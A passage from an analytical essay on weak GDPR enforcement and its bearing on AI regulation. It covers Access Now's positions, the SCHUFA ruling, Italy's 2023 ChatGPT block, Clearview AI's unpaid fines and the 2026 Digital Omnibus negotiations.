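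Complainants got less than Massé wanted. Every complaint must now end in a decision that they can challenge in court, and an authority cannot close a case as resolved if the complainant objects within four weeks. Complainants can also comment in writing on the preliminary findings, but they have no say over the scope of the investigation. They can see the file only if they request it and the decision may harm their interests, while the company gets access along with the findings and may also receive an oral hearing. Lawmakers justified the difference by saying that the two sides "are not in the same procedural situation", since only the company faces a penalty.

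Access Now had argued the opposite in 2023, pointing out that both sides are often heard under EU competition law. It also cited a General Court ruling that no regulation can exclude the right to be heard. The ruling is weaker support than it appears, because it concerns measures that harm the person affected, which a winning complainant has not suffered. The comparison with competition law is more persuasive because it suggests that hearing complainants properly is workable, whether or not the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires it.

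Massé demanded the same rules for national and cross-border cases, but the new law covers only cross-border ones. Two people with identical complaints may therefore have different rights, depending on where the company is based. A wider law would have been difficult to pass. Sweden's parliament formally objected that even the cross-border proposal took too much power from the member states, according to the European Parliament's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025).

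The Board will also have to publish yearly figures on cases opened and closed, complaints rejected and the average length of a case, which should make disputes like the one between ICCL and the Irish commission easier to settle. The deadlines for investigations cover only complaints lodged after 2 April 2027, so they will not help anyone already waiting. The first draft decisions under the 15-month limit will be due around October 2028. Meanwhile, the Irish commission's new cases, including simple queries, rose by 45% in 2025 to 16,160, and Mondaq's *DPC publishes annual report for 2025* reported that the increase had already affected handling times.

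## What weak enforcement means for automated decisions and AI

Massé's 2022 and 2023 reports barely discuss AI. The 2023 report brings it up in a footnote citing an article on AI regulation that she co-wrote two years earlier. She attached the footnote to her complaint that companies choose which GDPR duties to meet, so readers can piece together most of the link between slow enforcement and AI from her own writing.

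### Absorbed fines and selective compliance

In 2023 Massé wrote that slow enforcement had "likely delayed" a move away from "data-hungry corporate practices". Large technology companies had adopted the GDPR's vocabulary in their policies, but still made their money by collecting as much data as they could. Some might not know what data they held. She cited an internal Facebook document, obtained by the news site Motherboard, in which engineers worried that they could not adequately control or explain how the company's systems used data. Facebook denied that there was a problem.

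She also wrote that companies had so far been able to absorb their fines, and mentioned Amazon's €746 million fine. Amazon's sales in 2021 were about $470 billion, so the fine was less than one day's sales. The Luxembourg court has set the fine aside, so Amazon does not owe it for now.

Delay can make breaking the law profitable even when the fine is large. Suppose an unlawful practice earns a company €50 million a year, and the company sees a one-in-four chance of a €400 million fine. The expected fine is €100 million. If the authority decides within a year, the practice loses money on average. If the case takes five years, the company earns €250 million first and is €150 million ahead on average.

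Massé did not extend this argument to AI in her GDPR reports, but it probably applies more strongly there. A company that loses a case can delete a customer's file fairly easily, but removing that customer's data from a trained model is much harder. After four years, the company may also have built newer models and products on that model.

### Rights or risks

Fanny Hidvégi, Daniel Leufer and Massé wrote *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* for Access Now in February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. They opposed a risk-based approach, in which a company's duties depend on how risky a use of AI is. The Commission's 2020 White Paper had suggested special rules mainly for AI used both in a high-risk sector, such as health, and in a way likely to cause significant risks.

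Hidvégi, Leufer and Massé objected that this would have companies weigh their own operational risks against other people's rights, even though companies have an interest in playing down the dangers. They added that harmful uses could escape oversight if they were wrongly classed as low risk, such as software that guesses a person's gender from their face. Many people consider this software trivial, but it systematically misgenders trans people. They also thought no safeguard could make some uses acceptable, including remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

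They wanted a mandatory human rights impact assessment for every AI application, public or private. Anyone who wanted to develop or use a system would have to show that it did not violate human rights. Independent experts and regulators would assess the system before launch and regularly afterwards. A risk assessment could then help decide what followed. They also wanted outright bans on some uses, most urgently biometric mass surveillance. Another 61 organisations had joined Access Now in asking for such "red lines".

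Their model was the GDPR, which they described as a law built on rights that apply whatever the level of risk. They also wrote that human rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies’ interests", but the GDPR allows such a balance. Under Article 6, a company may use personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest", unless the person's interests or rights override it. The company makes that judgment first, and an authority may check it years later or never. That narrows their objection to who weighs the interests and whether anyone reviews the decision, which depends on enforcement.

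The best argument for the risk-based approach also concerns enforcement. In a Stanford working paper, Zhou (2025) suggested that sorting uses by risk may help authorities enforce the law more efficiently and direct their resources better. Massé's account of overstretched authorities supports this. An authority with two IT experts cannot properly review an assessment of every spam filter and chatbot in the country, and a duty that nobody checks encourages the selective compliance she complained about. Zhou also warned that the AI Act's categories may be ambiguous, one of the dangers raised in the 2021 article.

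The AI Act bans a short list of practices and puts heavier duties on high-risk uses. Public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that score borrowers, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. This falls well short of requiring an assessment for every application.

Access Now's view of the proposed AI Act softened a little during 2021. In April, it said in *EU takes minimal steps to regulate harmful AI systems, must go further* that the proposal fell short of the minimum needed to protect human rights. By August, it was calling the proposal a "workable framework" in need of "significant modifications" in its *Submission to the European Commission’s Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The submission included a section on gaps in enforcement and redress. These were the organisation's positions, although the April statement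 appears on Massé's profile. IAPP also lists her as a speaker on a 2022 panel about the AI Act.

Massé's most direct statement came in July 2023, in Access Now's response to the Procedural Regulation. She called the GDPR "the foundation" for the EU's wider digital agenda and for laws such as the AI Act, and said the stakes were "too high to fail at the enforcement hurdle".

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

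In its January 2020 paper for the Commission's expert group, Access Now said that the GDPR already applied to AI because it covers any technology that processes personal data. But it saw one gap, and wanted developers to account for harm from data that people had not supplied themselves, such as data a system had generated about them or taken from elsewhere. A credit score is one example.

Software now often helps decide who gets a loan or passes a recruitment test, two examples from Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must still let the person have a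 human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. In a 2017 post, Access Now predicted that the effect of this "right to explanation" would depend on how the courts interpreted it.

The courts did settle much of it. A German bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to banks. If that were right, Article 22 would have had little effect on credit scoring, because the agency would not be making the decision and the bank could say that an employee had made it.

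The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, though not necessarily to the algorithm. An applicant may still struggle to show how much weight the lender gave her score.

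SCHUFA does not fit Massé's diagnosis well. The applicant complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, which declined to act, and then sued the authority. The case therefore went through the courts, the slower route that complaints were supposed to spare people. But it did not involve the one-stop-shop, and lack of money does not seem to have been the problem. The obstacle was an unclear article of the GDPR, which more staff or a faster procedure would not have clarified.

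### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 (Meyer, 2023, *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe’s privacy*). Eleven days earlier, a data breach had let some users see other people's names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit card numbers. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop-shop did not apply and the Italian authority could act alone.

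The Italian regulator then set nine conditions for lifting its block on ChatGPT. Most required OpenAI to inform people and help them use their rights, according to Schjødt's *Italian DPA and ChatGPT*. OpenAI also had to plan an age check and use consent or legitimate interest, instead of its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their data. Chan (2023) reported that the service was back on 28 April after OpenAI said it had met the conditions.

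Within a month, a single authority had changed how the best-known AI product treated its users, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. This is the best evidence that the GDPR was the EU's first working instrument against AI harms, and it is in tension with describing the law as an enforcement failure. The case also fits Massé's account of why enforcement is weak, because it moved quickly without a lead authority.

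According to Chiara (2025), OpenAI later ran the required information campaign without first agreeing it with the authority, which also found the follow-up proposals inadequate. Chan (2024) reported in *ChatGPT accused of violating EU data privacy rules by Italian regulators* that the authority notified OpenAI of GDPR breaches in January 2024.

OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data the following month, which brought future cases under the one-stop-shop. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million for its earlier conduct and passed the file to the Irish Data Protection Commission to handle any continuing breaches. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. The block and the conditions attached to it produced the lasting changes, while the fine took another 20 months and may have had no effect.

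Ireland has also moved quickly on AI at times. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts after the Irish commission asked it to. That August, the commission went to the Irish High Court over X's use of posts to train its chatbot Grok, and within days X agreed to suspend the practice. So a lead authority can act fast if it uses its urgent powers. Both stops were temporary, though, and Meta began training the following year.

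### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool to search them. It had no establishment in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total almost €96 million.

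There is no public sign that any authority has collected its fines from Clearview. The company said it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, arguing that the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

Massé's remedies would hardly have helped against Clearview. Several authorities ruled without waiting for a lead authority and agreed that Clearview had broken the law, but they had no way to make a company without European assets pay. The case also weakens the idea discussed above of treating large companies as having no main establishment. Meta or Google would find it much harder to ignore a fine, though, because they have offices and revenue in Europe.

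Authorities can do more about Clearview's customers, as Sweden's did in 2021 when it fined the Swedish police for using the tool. The AI Act has since banned creating facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, but fines under that law may be no easier to collect.

### The cost of uneven enforcement

Four days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, the headline of The Next Web's *Italy’s ChatGPT ban sets a worrying precedent for EU startups* (2023) expressed a concern that has since grown. If authorities read the same law differently, a company cannot know where in Europe its product is legal. A start-up that cannot pay lawyers in every country, as a large company can, may launch elsewhere.

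The later article *AI at risk in the EU* compares Meta's experience in Britain and the EU, which have broadly the same data protection rules. The British regulator quickly accepted legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's AI training, while the European Data Protection Board took months to issue an opinion that each national authority still had to interpret. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek appeared, Italy banned it while other authorities opened investigations.

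These cases show uncertainty, but they are weak evidence of harm to European start-ups because Meta and DeepSeek are foreign companies. The complaint also overlaps with Massé's. She wanted authorities to follow the same procedure and decide on time, which would help companies that want a clear answer as well as people who want a remedy.

Other critics think regulators interpret the law too strictly. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argued that regulators' "maximalist readings" had made reform of the GDPR necessary. On that view, stronger enforcement would make matters worse unless the law changed first.

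### Who will enforce the AI Act

The AI Act leaves most supervision to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products on sale follow the rules. Data protection authorities have a role in some cases, as *EU Digital Laws* explains. For certain sensitive uses, such as biometric systems in policing, the Act generally steers governments towards choosing them as supervisors. In 2025 the organisers of the CPDP conference panel *Effective Remedies for AI-Induced Harms* described data protection authorities as "strong contenders" for the wider supervisory role because of their experience with new technologies and fundamental rights.

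That experience is useful, but an authority with a backlog of complaints would have to divide its few technical staff between two laws. Zhou expected the GDPR's problems, including inconsistent application and limited deterrence, to "echo" under the AI Act because both laws rely heavily on national authorities.

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has the Commission's AI Office supervise general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, for the whole EU. A company therefore cannot choose its supervisor for these models by opening an office in Dublin. This resembles Massé's 2022 suggestion of giving an EU body more power in large cases, though the Commission is less independent of politics than the Board. Individuals can complain to a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, but the authority does not have to give them the kind of decision that the GDPR requires, so someone harmed by an AI system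 may still need the GDPR.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), its AI part, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. The data part, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation.

The Commission proposed several GDPR changes that matter for AI, summarised in the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*. Companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, with extra safeguards and an unconditional right for individuals to opt out. They could also process some sensitive data, such as health information, that remained in their datasets. Under Article 22, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for a lender to automate loan refusals,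 although applicants would keep the right to contest them.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that the GDPR would apply only to those actually able to identify the person. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the idea failed after the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, jointly opposed it. The member states kept the existing definition and asked the Board for guidance on when data counts as anonymous.

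The governments changed their minds about AI training. In April 2026 a compromise text rejected the new clause, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* presented the rejection as final. But the position the governments later agreed included the clause again, renumbered as Article 88bis. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) dates that agreement to 21 October.

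How much the clause would change is disputed. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems called it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb reads the text as assuming that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for chats and posts from decades ago. It also says the promised safeguards only repeat duties already in the GDPR. Cornelißen described a smaller change, since AI companies already rely on legitimate interest and the clause would settle a legal argument in their favour. Italy's authority had accepted legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for OpenAI in 2023.

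If companies must still weigh their interest against people's rights in each case, authorities will have to check how they do it, and the clause will protect people only as well as it is enforced. If noyb is right, authorities will have much less to check.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, but noyb wrote that Germany had supported it. Both could be true if Germany accepted the AI clause and opposed the package for other reasons. Rudl mentioned that Germany wanted an impact assessment and objected to the cookie rules.

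Access Now had opposed reopening the GDPR since 2020, and other groups now make a similar case. On the proposal's first anniversary, a coalition of civil society groups, unions, academics and companies warned that the proposal would weaken fundamental rights and create more legal uncertainty (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

These negotiations partly support Massé's warning that a reform could weaken the law. Once the text was open to amendment, a clause on AI training that governments had rejected in the spring returned by the autumn. But governments also refused to narrow the definition of personal data, a change that would probably have done more damage, so reopening the law has not led to a general collapse of its protections. Her warning predates both the package and her move to the Commission.

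The European Parliament had planned to agree on its position in February 2027, after which talks with the governments could begin. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October. In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv said in *Digital Omnibus* that a split within the EPP, the largest group, had paused Parliament's negotiations.
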